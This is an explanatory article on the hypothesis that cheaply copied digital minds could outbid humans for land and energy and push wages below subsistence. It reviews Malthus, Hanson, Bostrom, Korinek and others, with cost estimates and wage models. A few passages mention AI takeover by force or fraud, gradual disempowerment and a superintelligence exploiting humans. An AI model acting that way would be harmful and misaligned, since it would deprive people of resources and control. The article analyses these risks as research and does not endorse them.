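# Malthusian competition between digital and biological minds

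## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

Malthusian competition between digital and biological minds is a hypothetical economic process in which a fast-growing population of minds that run on computers outcompetes humans for land, energy and income, until humans can no longer afford to live or to raise children. This could happen without anyone wishing humans harm. If sellers simply take the best offer, the price of the things humans need can rise beyond what humans can pay. The name refers to the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), who argued that population growth keeps ordinary people near the edge of survival.

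A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It may be a trained AI system or an emulation (often called an "upload" or "em" in the literature), which reproduces the working structure of a particular human brain. The word "mind" implies nothing about consciousness. Rethink Priorities (2026), a research organisation that has tried to forecast the number of digital minds, likewise identifies them by observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence. "Human" means a biological human throughout.

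The argument runs in six steps:

1. Digital minds can do all the work that anyone pays for.
2. Digital minds, or the firms that run them, can make copies quickly, with every skill intact.
3. A digital mind has a lower subsistence cost than a human: it needs fewer resources to go on existing and working.
4. Some inputs are fixed factors, meaning that investment cannot increase their supply. Land and sunlight are the usual examples.
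5. Those inputs go to whoever pays most.
6. Digital minds therefore multiply until wages fall below a human's subsistence cost and fixed factors cost more than humans can pay, and humans lose the means to live.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the argument as stated, because someone without a wage can still live on rent, dividends or a pension. The argument also needs humans to have too little of these, and much of the serious disagreement is about whether they would.

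### Malthus's mechanism

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus argued that unchecked population doubles at regular intervals (1, 2, 4, 8) while food production grows only by a fixed amount (1, 2, 3, 4), so the food supply eventually limits population. Economists now usually explain the argument in terms of land and wages.

In a country with a fixed area of farmland, each extra worker raises the harvest by less than the one before, because everyone has less land to work with. The extra output from one more unit of an input is called its marginal product, and in a competitive market it sets the input's price. No farmer will pay a labourer more than the labourer adds to the harvest, and rival farmers bid the wage up to that amount. The rest of the harvest goes to the landowners as rent, the income from owning an input whose supply is fixed. While the wage is above the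 subsistence cost, more children survive and the population grows, which pushes the marginal product and the wage back down. If the wage falls below the subsistence cost, the population shrinks. The population settles where a typical worker earns just enough to live, which is called the Malthusian equilibrium.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, a study of English wages from 1250 to 1870, write the wage in such an economy as

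$$W = (1-\alpha)\,A\left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where Z is land, L is the number of workers, A is productivity and α measures how much land matters in production. Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Let Z be 100, A be 2 and α be one half, which makes the wage 10/√L, and let a worker need 1 unit to live. With 25 workers the wage is 2, so the population grows. At 100 workers the wage is 1 and growth stops. Output is then 200, of which landowners take half. Now double productivity. The wage jumps to 2, the population grows to 400, and the wage is back at 1. The country holds four times as many people, none of the workers is any better off, and rents have quadrupled.

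England behaved roughly like this for three centuries. Plague cut the population in half between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. But population responded slowly to wages. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real incomes added only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade to population growth, and that half of the gap left by a plague remained more than a century later. Even modest productivity growth could therefore keep wages well above subsistence for centuries.

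### The escape, and what copying changes

That slowness is a large part of why industrial economies escaped the Malthusian trap. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, credit capital accumulation and rapid technical progress, which kept production ahead of what people needed to survive, and parents' choice to have fewer children. Land also mattered less once steam engines burned coal, because energy no longer had to come from woods and pasture. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes the change as a shift in which input was scarce. In the Malthusian era, land was scarce and workers were plentiful. In the industrial age, factories could multiply faster than workers, so labour became the scarce input and wages rose about twentyfold along with output.

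All of this depends on workers taking a long time to produce, but digital minds can be copied quickly. Hanson (1994) pointed out in *If Uploads Come First* that a copy of an emulation needs no childhood or schooling, so the population could grow as fast as factories can make hardware. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, puts the potential doubling time at days or less.

Hardware is the main limit at present. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an example from September 2026, when OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematics problem. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most advanced agents at the same time. Copying the software takes almost no time, but the number of agents running at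 once can grow only as fast as chip production and efficiency allow. That growth takes longer than the days Bostrom describes, but far less time than the generations England's population took to recover after the plague.

In the invented country, 100 workers live at subsistence. If digital workers arrive who can do the same job for a subsistence cost of 0.1, they multiply until the wage falls to 0.1, which happens at 10,000 workers. Output rises tenfold, from 200 to 2,000, and rents also rise tenfold. A human still needs 1 unit to live but now earns a tenth of that. An economy can therefore be richer than ever, with landowners doing very well, while wages are too low for any human to live on.

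The example depends on land being fixed and important. The smaller α is, the more workers it takes to lower the wage, and if α is zero, the wage never falls. Korinek's 2024 model of an economy with human-level AI has no fixed factors, and capital and machines both accumulate without bound. Korinek and Stiglitz concede in a footnote that AI might lift one resource constraint after another, since humans use only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Bostrom replies that this would only delay the problem. Even if a civilisation spread outwards at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of elapsed time, while unrestrained copying would grow the population exponentially and eventually outpace them. The mathematics seems right, but the length of the delay is a separate question, and it would matter a great deal to anyone alive in the meantime.

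### From Butler to the present

Samuel Butler raised the prospect in 1863 in a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. He expected machines to succeed humanity but to treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would depend on humans to feed them, mend them and, above all, build more of them. He allowed that machines might one day reproduce by themselves. The letter ends abruptly with a call to destroy every machine. Hanson's essay supplied the economics of copying, and its tone is cheerful. In it, wages fall towards subsistence but total wealth rises, so people with diversified investments can stop working and still grow richer. Bostrom started from the same copying but described a world that ends in a "whimper", where competition gradually eliminates everything people value unless a single decision-making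 power at the top of the world order prevents it. Hanson later expanded his essay into a book, *The Age of Em*. In a 2016 review at Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan called Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological humans, but one that finally works when minds copy like software.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, formally modelled humans and machines as two populations that absorb resources, supply labour and multiply, and found that the human population dwindles to nothing except in three special cases. The debate picked up again in January 2025, when Barnett (2025) published *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* and Kulveit and colleagues (2025) published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that humans could gradually lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Lo and Zhao, writing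 in November 2026, open with Butler's line about kindness and ask what becomes of that kindness as machines need humans less. In their model, machines' dependence on humans gives humans some protection, which can disappear as AI systems learn to maintain and replicate themselves.

### AI systems and emulations

Hanson assumed that emulations would come before human-level AI because he thought intelligence was very hard to design from scratch. But so far nobody has emulated a human brain, while firms run thousands of AI agents. Most of his argument also applies to AI, because quick copying, low running costs and bidding for land work the same way for both kinds of software.

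Hanson's account of how far wages fall depends on the digital minds being uploaded humans. In his example, an emulated lawyer agrees to another copy only if she thinks its life would be worth living at the wage on offer, so wages drop to the lowest that any one capable upload will accept. Human preferences limit copying at first, but selection then favours the uploads with the fewest scruples about it. With an AI system, there may be no such limit even at first. Its owner can keep adding copies for as long as each one earns more than its hardware and electricity cost.

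Emulations and AI systems also differ in who owns them. An emulation of a person has an obvious claim to keep its own earnings, but a firm can own an AI system, and then everything the system earns beyond its running costs goes to humans. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore begin their Malthusian scenario by supposing that humans do not, or cannot, assert ownership over the AI. Someone who believes that an emulation continues the original person's life might also regard a world of emulations as humanity surviving in another form, which is harder to say of a world of AI systems.

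### Four kinds of loss, and a fifth thing

Writers on the subject use "displacement" for at least four different losses, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for the next.

The mildest form of the worry is job loss. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show how far this can go without malice or ignorance. Every firm in their model understands that workers without wages buy less. But a firm that automates keeps its cost savings while its competitors bear part of the lost sales, so firms automate more than is good for either workers or owners. This result concerns employment and spending, and does not imply that anyone goes hungry.

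People can also lose their share of wealth. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once machines can produce without human workers, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, and the heirs of the most patient investors will end up with almost everything. Those heirs are human, so most people would be losing their share to a few other people. A small share need not mean poverty. If output grew a thousandfold while the human share fell from all of it to 1%, humans would have ten times as much as before. This is reassuring only if food and housing do not rise in price along with everything else, and by the Malthusian argument, anything that requires land might.

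Low wages would leave people unable to afford necessities only if they lacked enough income from other sources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports Barnett's odds that wages fall below subsistence as roughly 33% within 20 years and 67% within a century. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that wages will collapse but that most people will be vastly better off, since wages are just one source of income. Hanson made a similar point to Gizmodo about a world of emulations, saying that most humans would need stocks, property or some other asset besides their ability to work in order to survive.

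Extinction would be the last stage, and it could happen without famine. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that fertility is now largely a matter of choice, so humans could die out if a growing number of people decided that space and education cost too much for them to have the children they wanted. If women averaged 1.4 children, where replacement takes about 2.1, each generation would be two thirds the size of the one before, and a population of eight billion would fall to about 140 million after ten generations. Birth rates have already fallen below replacement in many countries for reasons unrelated to digital minds, so a shrinking population would not by itself show that this process was under way. Extinction would also require the decline to continue until no one was left, which is a much stronger claim than that it might begin.

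In Korinek and Stiglitz's Malthusian scenario, property rights remain intact. This differs from a hostile takeover, in which AI systems seize what they want by force or fraud, a possibility they mention only in footnotes. An AI system that never broke a law or told a lie could still outbid a family for its home, so safeguards against theft and violence would not prevent this.

The motives that might restrain a conqueror would not protect humans from Malthusian competition either. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a greedy superintelligence with a monopoly over humans would not plunder them completely because it would have a stake in what they produce, much as a settled autocrat prefers taxing to looting. That stake lasts only while human output is worth more than the cost of keeping humans alive, a condition that fails if the Malthusian argument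 is right.

Humans who lose out economically could then lose their property too, because property rights need someone to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues read Korinek and Stiglitz as warning that such humans might be too weak to defend what they still owned. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz lists among their unstated assumptions that private property claims hold indefinitely and at any scale, even when machines can easily outthink the owners.

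## How much does each kind of mind need to live and work?

The Malthusian argument depends on digital minds having a lower subsistence cost than humans. For competition, the relevant comparison is the resources each kind of mind uses per unit of useful work, not the power each mind draws. An employer choosing between a human on 100 watts and a digital mind on 1,000 will choose the digital mind if it does the work of twenty people. A digital mind can also run at half speed on half the hardware, which halves its power draw without making its work any cheaper.

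### What a human needs

An adult body uses about 100 watts on average, supplied by roughly 2,100 kilocalories of food a day. The brain uses about 20 of those watts. People also heat homes, drive and buy manufactured goods, so total energy use averages about 9 kilowatts per person in the United States, 2.4 kilowatts worldwide and a little under 1 kilowatt in India. In the poorest countries, it is only about 100 to 200 watts, excluding firewood.

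The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland for just over eight billion people, or 0.2 hectares each, not counting pasture. Much of this cropland grows animal feed, fuel and fibre. At the average cereal yield of about 4 tonnes per hectare, someone living on grain alone would need about 0.06 hectares. Growing the food for an ordinary diet also takes roughly 3,000 litres of water a day, most of it rain.

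Humans also take around twenty years to raise and educate. Over that time, a person eats about 17 megawatt-hours of food, and an American uses about 1,600 megawatt-hours of energy in total. People also spend most of their days not working, but still have living costs on those days. Someone who lives to 80 and works 230 days a year for 45 years needs almost three days of living costs covered for each day worked.

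### What a digital worker needs

AI models run on accelerators, which are chips that do many calculations in parallel. Analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's stock needed over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI lists the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs, or 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100-equivalent. The New Carlisle power figure is the better guide to subsistence needs because it also covers the cooling and networking that chips need to work.

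It is harder to estimate how much work one chip can do. Before AI systems did much paid work, the human brain was the best available guide. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how much computation would match the brain. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s (basic arithmetic operations per second) would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. That is roughly the peak speed of a single H100. He was very uncertain, though, and his estimate based on the signals neurons send each other ranged from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

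Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) gives a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It starts with the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using to run its models, which could produce about 19 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) a day. It then combines two ways of converting tokens into workers. The first assumes that a human thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers. The second is based on how many tokens the model GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a skilled human an hour. It used between 100,000 and a million, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

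Dividing the same hardware's computing power by Carlsmith's figure for the brain gives only about 100,000 workers. So on tasks AI can do, it seems to need far less computation than the brain comparison suggested, but GPT-5 could not do everything those 7 million people would do in a real job.

Seven million digital workers on 480,000 chips is about 15 workers per chip. At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, each worker draws about 108 watts, almost exactly what a human body uses. The match is a coincidence, and the 90% interval runs from 2.5 watts to 1.9 kilowatts. Still, it suggests that digital workers in 2025 had no great energy advantage over the human body alone, only over the body plus everything else a human uses.

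The same figures give a rough subsistence cost in money. If a $50,000 chip lasts five years and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the chip costs $10,000 a year to own and $1,100 a year to power. Split among 15 digital workers, that is around $2 a day each, below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. Epoch AI's interval gives a range of 5 cents to $36 a day each. Customers pay more because the price also has to cover idle chips, research and profit, but GPT-5 cost $1 to $10 for a task that would take a software engineer an hour, at a cost of $50 to $100.

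About nine tenths of that $2 pays for hardware and the rest for electricity. For now, a digital worker's subsistence cost therefore depends mainly on hardware, which investment can make more of, rather than on a fixed factor. The cost would rise to about $6.50 a day if chips became obsolete after a year and a half, as Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) assume in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*.

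Manufacturing the hardware makes up a smaller share of a digital mind's environmental impact than of its financial cost. Tomlinson and colleagues use a figure of 2,500 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e, which converts all greenhouse gases into one unit) for making a server, about as much as an American accounts for in two months. A data centre that cools by evaporation might also use one or two litres of water per kilowatt-hour, or 3 to 5 litres to produce what a human does in a workday.

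### Making another worker

Training a model is roughly equivalent to raising and educating a human, and for early models it took a similar amount of energy. Training GPT-3, a 2020 model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours by the figure Tomlinson and colleagues use, somewhat less than an American uses by the age of twenty. But a firm trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. Later models took far more energy to train, but the amount per worker is still small because many copies share the same training. If a training run used 400,000 megawatt-hours and the copies did the work of 7 million people, the training energy would come to 57 kilowatt-hours per person, which a human body uses in food in just over three weeks.

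An AI model can be copied quickly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion parameters (the numbers that training sets) take up about 500 gigabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection would move them in 40 seconds. Often no copy is needed, because one rack of 72 chips can use a single set of parameters for many conversations at once. Epoch AI calculates that, before allowing for real-world inefficiencies, a rack becomes more efficient as users are added, up to about 870 simultaneous users making short requests or 130 making longer ones. Each extra user with a short request needs only about 280 megabytes of memory.

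This also makes it hard to say how many digital minds a rack contains, which is another reason to count work instead of minds. Emulations would probably share hardware less easily, because two emulated people have different brains, and even two copies of the same person would need separate storage for whatever each learned after the copying.

### One person's cropland

Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, points out that land used for food could generally support computer hardware instead. If solar panels covered the 0.2 hectares of cropland that correspond to one person, how much work could the electricity do?

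Sunlight in a fairly sunny place averages about 200 watts per square metre over the year, including nights. Panels turn about a fifth of it into electricity, and a solar farm leaves gaps between rows, so it produces about 10 watts per square metre of land. The plot's 2,000 square metres would supply 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run about 13 H100-equivalents at 1.6 kilowatts each. By Epoch AI's median estimate, these could do 185 human workdays of work every day. This ignores losses in storing power for the night and the land needed to make the panels and chips.

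The answer moves a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Change | Human workdays of work per day |
|---|---|
| None | 185 |
| A grain-only diet, so 0.06 hectares | 55 |
| A cloudy country, at 5 watts per square metre | 90 |
| Tightly packed panels in a desert, at 20 watts per square metre | 370 |
| 670 watts per chip, from The Decoder's figures | 435 |
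| Low end of Epoch AI's range for workers | 10 |
| High end of the same range | 8,000 |
| Workers counted by Carlsmith's brain estimate | 3 |

The weather and the diet matter much less than how much work each chip does. Estimates for newer hardware span a similarly wide range. Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text the model has to process at once. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts with cooling, and such a model uses as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did, chips powered by the plot could do between 16 and 6,000 workdays of work a day. Long agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, are near the bottom of that range.

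All these figures are for AI systems. An emulation would probably need much more computing power, because it has to reproduce how a brain works rather than just match its output. If that took 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, one emulation would need at least a thousand H100s and as much land as it takes to grow food for about 80 people. On present hardware, a human would then need far fewer resources.

Most of the digital advantage in this example comes from solar panels capturing more energy than crops do, rather than from efficient chips. The plot can supply 100 watts as food or 20,000 watts as electricity, a 200-fold difference, while a digital worker and a human body draw about the same power. Crops store only a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches them, and people feed much of the harvest to animals. Humans could close some of this gap. Companies already grow edible bacteria on hydrogen made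 with electricity, and if such a process turned a tenth of its electricity into food, 100 square metres of solar farm would feed a person. The example shows how much a digital employer could afford to offer for a field, but panels also work on roofs and in deserts, so the employer might not want fertile land first.

### How much of a human's footprint belongs to the work?

Tomlinson and colleagues made the best-known direct comparison of resources per unit of work, estimating the emissions from writing one page. For the AI, they added the emissions from running a query to a share of those from training, assuming that the developer retrained the model every month and that it answered ten million queries a day. They estimated 2.2 grams of CO2e per query for ChatGPT and 1.6 grams for another model, BLOOM. For the human, they used Mark Twain's pace of about 300 words an hour and counted an hour's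 share of the person's total annual emissions for each hour of writing. By this method, an American emits 1,400 grams while writing a 250-word page, and an Indian emits 180 grams.

"The Carbon Emissions of Writing and Illustrating Are Lower for AI than for Humans" concludes that AI emits between 130 and 1,500 times less carbon per page of text than a human writer. Dividing the paper's human figures by its per-query AI figures gives somewhat smaller ratios, from about 80 to 900, but the gap is still large.

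Tomlinson's university reported that the study had caused controversy even before it was published (UC Irvine, 2023). The main difficulty is that a writer who hands a page over to AI still eats and heats the house. If the person's life goes on as before, the only emissions saved are those of the computer they would have typed on, which Tomlinson and colleagues put at 27 grams for a laptop. That is still about 12 times ChatGPT's figure, but someone also has to write the request and check the result. If checking took 20 minutes and that time counted at the American rate, the AI-assisted page would account for about 600 grams, and AI's advantage would shrink to little more than twofold. In the UC Irvine article, Tomlinson conceded that AI is "a train wreck" next to a word processor, but argued that a human collaborator is the fairer comparison.

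For climate policy, the objection seems right to me in substance: emissions that would happen anyway are no reason to prefer AI.

 

The Malthusian question is how much a worker needs in order to exist. A person's wage must also cover nights, weekends and holidays, so counting only the hours spent writing understates what the human needs. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year lives through 8,760, and counting all of them would raise the American figure to nearly 7,000 grams per page. But an average American lives far above subsistence. The Indian figure is closer to what a human needs, and a true minimum would be lower still.

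The comparison is also out of date. Tomlinson and colleagues wrote that an in-depth, heavily referenced article was beyond AI. AI can now write one, but longer work takes more computation than a single reply. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, an article for Nvidia, cites data showing that agentic tasks use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

### Where humans are still ahead

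If Carlsmith's central figure is right, the brain performs about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule. An H100 drawing 700 watts performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, so the brain is some 35 times more efficient. The brain is about nine times more efficient than a newer Blackwell rack, which does less precise arithmetic and draws perhaps 130 kilowatts. The H100 is more efficient than the brain at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, but thousands of times less efficient at the top.

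The mind that uses less energy per operation does not necessarily do more work, though. Barnett argues that evolution did not shape humans for a modern economy: they tire, lose concentration and forget things. An AI system without those weaknesses would get more done per unit of energy even on hardware no more efficient than biology.

Bodies have other advantages. They heal, and they can keep going for eighty years on food and water, while a broken chip needs a replacement from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Bodies can also do manual work. The figures above cover only work at a computer, and a digital mind that lays bricks or repairs pipes also needs a robot, with its own motors, materials and maintenance.

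Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines rely on scarcer ones that take enormous amounts of energy to recover once they have scattered through the environment. Pueyo therefore thinks that some human work could survive where it takes no great mental or physical capacity and humans use less energy than machines. This might slow the growth of digital populations, but it is weak protection for humans because, as Pueyo acknowledges, engineers might find ways to build machines from more sustainable materials.

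### How far could the gap widen?

The digital side of the budget changes every year, while human needs stay nearly constant. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. At the higher rate, capacity doubles about every five and a half months. The two rates differ because running an agent depends heavily on moving data around, and the index behind the estimate includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced that index.

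That growth comes from both more chips and better ones, so it does not show that the energy each agent needs fell by a factor of 4.6. For efficiency alone, Koparkar reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system handles up to 30 times as much agentic work per megawatt as its predecessor, the GB300, which is the manufacturer's best case. If a third of that gain held up in ordinary use, a digital worker would need much less energy than a human body.

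In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) take Epoch AI's estimate of how many agents could run on the chips made through 2027 and convert it into working hours. The most capable agents, running day and night, could supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure is 8 billion, more than twice the number of people who now have jobs. These figures compare hours worked, not output, and the quality of the agents' work varies.

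Computers are still far from the physical limits on their energy efficiency. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules of heat. An H100 uses about 7 × 10<sup>-13</sup> joules per operation, over 200 million times as much. Even if each operation has to erase a thousand bits, efficiency could improve 200,000-fold, and computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do better. Solar panels have much less room to improve. They can convert at most about 87% of sunlight into electricity, just over four times what ordinary panels convert today.

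Heat is a more immediate limit on Earth. Pueyo notes that all the energy an economy uses ends up warming the planet, even if it comes from nuclear fusion or solar panels in space. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight. Releasing heat equal to 1% of that would warm the planet about as strongly as the greenhouse gases humans have added so far. This is about 60 times the power humanity uses now, and it could run about 11 trillion digital workers at 108 watts each, or more than a thousand for every person alive.

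## Would human wages fall below the cost of living?

Human wages would not necessarily fall to $2 a day if a digital worker cost $2 a day. Machines have been getting cheaper for two centuries, and wages in rich countries have risen over the same period. A machine that takes over one job makes other jobs more valuable, because people are still needed for work such as design, driving or repair. The argument for expecting wages to fall is that this benefit ends once machines can do the other jobs too.

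### From helpers to rivals

Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, compares tasks to a landscape. Humans have the greatest advantage on the high ground, and the sea covers the tasks that machines do more cheaply, rising as machines improve. In the 1920s, mass-produced cars cut the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised the pay of machinists and car designers, whose work now mattered more. Workers as a group can gain as long as there are plenty of tasks on dry land for them to move to.

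Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), turned this into a growth model. He lined up all jobs by how many machines it takes to match one human. Machines do the jobs where that number is low, and humans do the rest. In the job at the border, hiring a human must cost the same as running the machines that could replace one, so

$$\text{human wage} = \text{cost of one machine} \times \text{machines needed to match a human in the border job}$$

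Suppose a machine costs $2 a day, and a human does as much as 50 machines in the border job, where employing either costs the same for the same work. The human earns $100 a day. If the machine's cost then falls to $1 and humans move to jobs where each does as much as 150 machines, pay rises to $150. But if no human can do more than 200 machines in any job, pay must eventually fall as machines get cheaper. At 25 cents a machine, the human earns at most $50, and at 1 cent, at most $2. Wages can keep rising only if the human advantage has no upper limit and grows proportionally faster than the machine's cost falls.

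The change could be quick. In one of Hanson's illustrations, computer prices halve every two years, output per person grows 22% a year, and the share of job types done by machines rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years.

Emulations would push pay down further, because copying the best worker would cost an employer no more than copying an average one. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get a second emulation to compete. If training a lawyer cost $1 million and that cost were spread over a million copies, training would add $1 per copy. A human lawyer could charge no more than the copies do. According to a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes at Econlib, lawyers would therefore no longer cost more than janitors, so firms would hire more lawyers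 and fewer janitors than they do now.

### The wage in one equation

Barnett's 2025 article for Epoch AI makes a similar argument with a standard production function:

$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}W^{c}, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

Y is output, A is technology, L is labour (human and digital together), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The marginal product of labour, and so the wage, is

$$w = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = a\,A\,L^{a-1}K^{b}W^{c} = \frac{aY}{L}$$

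Let a be 0.6, b be 0.3 and c be 0.1, and suppose digital workers multiply the labour force by 1,000 while the amount of land stays the same. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage falls to about half its old level (1,000<sup>-0.4</sup> × 1,000<sup>0.3</sup>), and technology would have to double to restore it. If capital grows only tenfold, the wage falls to about 13% of its old level (1,000<sup>-0.4</sup> × 10<sup>0.3</sup>), and technology would have to improve eightfold. The table shows each input's earnings as a multiple of their old level, with no change in technology.

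| | Wage | Earnings per unit of capital | Rent per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and capital both grow 1,000-fold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Labour grows 1,000-fold, capital tenfold | 0.13 | 13 | 130 |

A shortage of capital should correct itself, since investors will rush to build anything that earns 13 times what it used to, but it might last for years. Barnett points out that doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking, while the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years. High rents, however, cannot increase the supply of land.

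Are these wages too low to live on? Someone who earned $150 a day would now earn $75 or about $19, which is well above the World Bank's $3 poverty line. But that line assumes today's prices. Dividing the wage by the rent on land gives

$$\frac{w}{r} = \frac{a}{c}\cdot\frac{W}{L}$$

In this model, the amount of land a day's pay can rent does not depend on technology or capital. If the labour force grows 1,000-fold, a day's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before, even if better technology lets it buy as much of everything else.

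Suppose an invented economy has the world's 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, shared among about 3.6 billion workers. A year's pay rents 2.7 hectares before the digital workers arrive and 27 square metres afterwards. Growing a grain-only diet for one person takes about 600 square metres. If land earned 1% of output instead of 10%, the wage would barely fall when measured in goods in general, but it would still rent only 270 square metres.

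Korinek (2024) warns in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that computers, robots and human labour may become relatively cheaper while energy, food and housing become relatively more expensive. The formula may exaggerate the effect, because it assumes landowners always receive the same share of output. Producers who could easily replace land with something else would bid less for it. Better food technology would also help, though general technical progress would not be enough. For example, bacteria grown with solar electricity might feed a person from 100 square metres.

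### Wages can collapse before automation is complete

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) breaks work into many small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. At any time, machines can do every task up to some level of difficulty. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can add to output. Workers are well paid as long as there is enough capital for the automated tasks and too few humans for the others.

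That scarcity ends when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

$$\hat\Phi = \frac{K/L}{1+K/L}$$

where one unit of capital does as much automated work as one human. With 10 units of capital per human, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Beyond it, there are more humans than the remaining tasks need, so some go back to competing with machines, and everyone's wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. In one example that Korinek and Suh plot, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%, with roughly a tenth of all tasks still beyond any machine.

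They simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
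| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

(AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a human can.)

With the parameters Korinek and Suh use, the wage "collapse" is a fall from about 1.4 to 0.5, so someone earning $60,000 a year would end up earning about $21,000. That would ruin many households, but it is not below subsistence at today's prices.

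When Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor, such as land, that earns 10% of output, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Labour stops being scarce after 25 years, although there are always tasks that only humans can do. Growing capital had kept labour scarce, but the fixed factor eventually stops that growth. The wage then settles at the return investors require on capital, which is 0.14 with the same parameters, a tenth of the starting wage in the main simulations.

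### The cost of a replacement

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, AGI can do any job, but each job uses computing power that could have done something else. A worker's pay therefore settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace them. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches a similar result, in which workers whom AI can replace earn exactly the price of the AI while firms are moving from human workers to AI.

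Restrepo then proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If 1% of the workforce moved into a zone where nobody uses AI, they would produce as much as such a group did before AGI. If they earned less than that outside the zone, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must earn at least that much outside.

The proof works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, as Restrepo acknowledges. In the invented country from the start, 100 people on 100 units of land produced 200 and paid half of it in rent. Once digital workers arrive, the same land rents for 1,000. People in an AI-free zone would still produce 200, so they could not afford the rent. If they owned the land, they could carry on as before, though they would be five times better off renting it out. Restrepo still argues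 that wages and rents together must rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But this protects humans only as a group, and only if they keep the land, so it guarantees nothing to a tenant whose only income is a wage.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the gains to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo. They mention rare earth minerals as another input that AI might not be able to replace. They also object to Restrepo's comparison of full automation with none, since today's economy is already partly automated and wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

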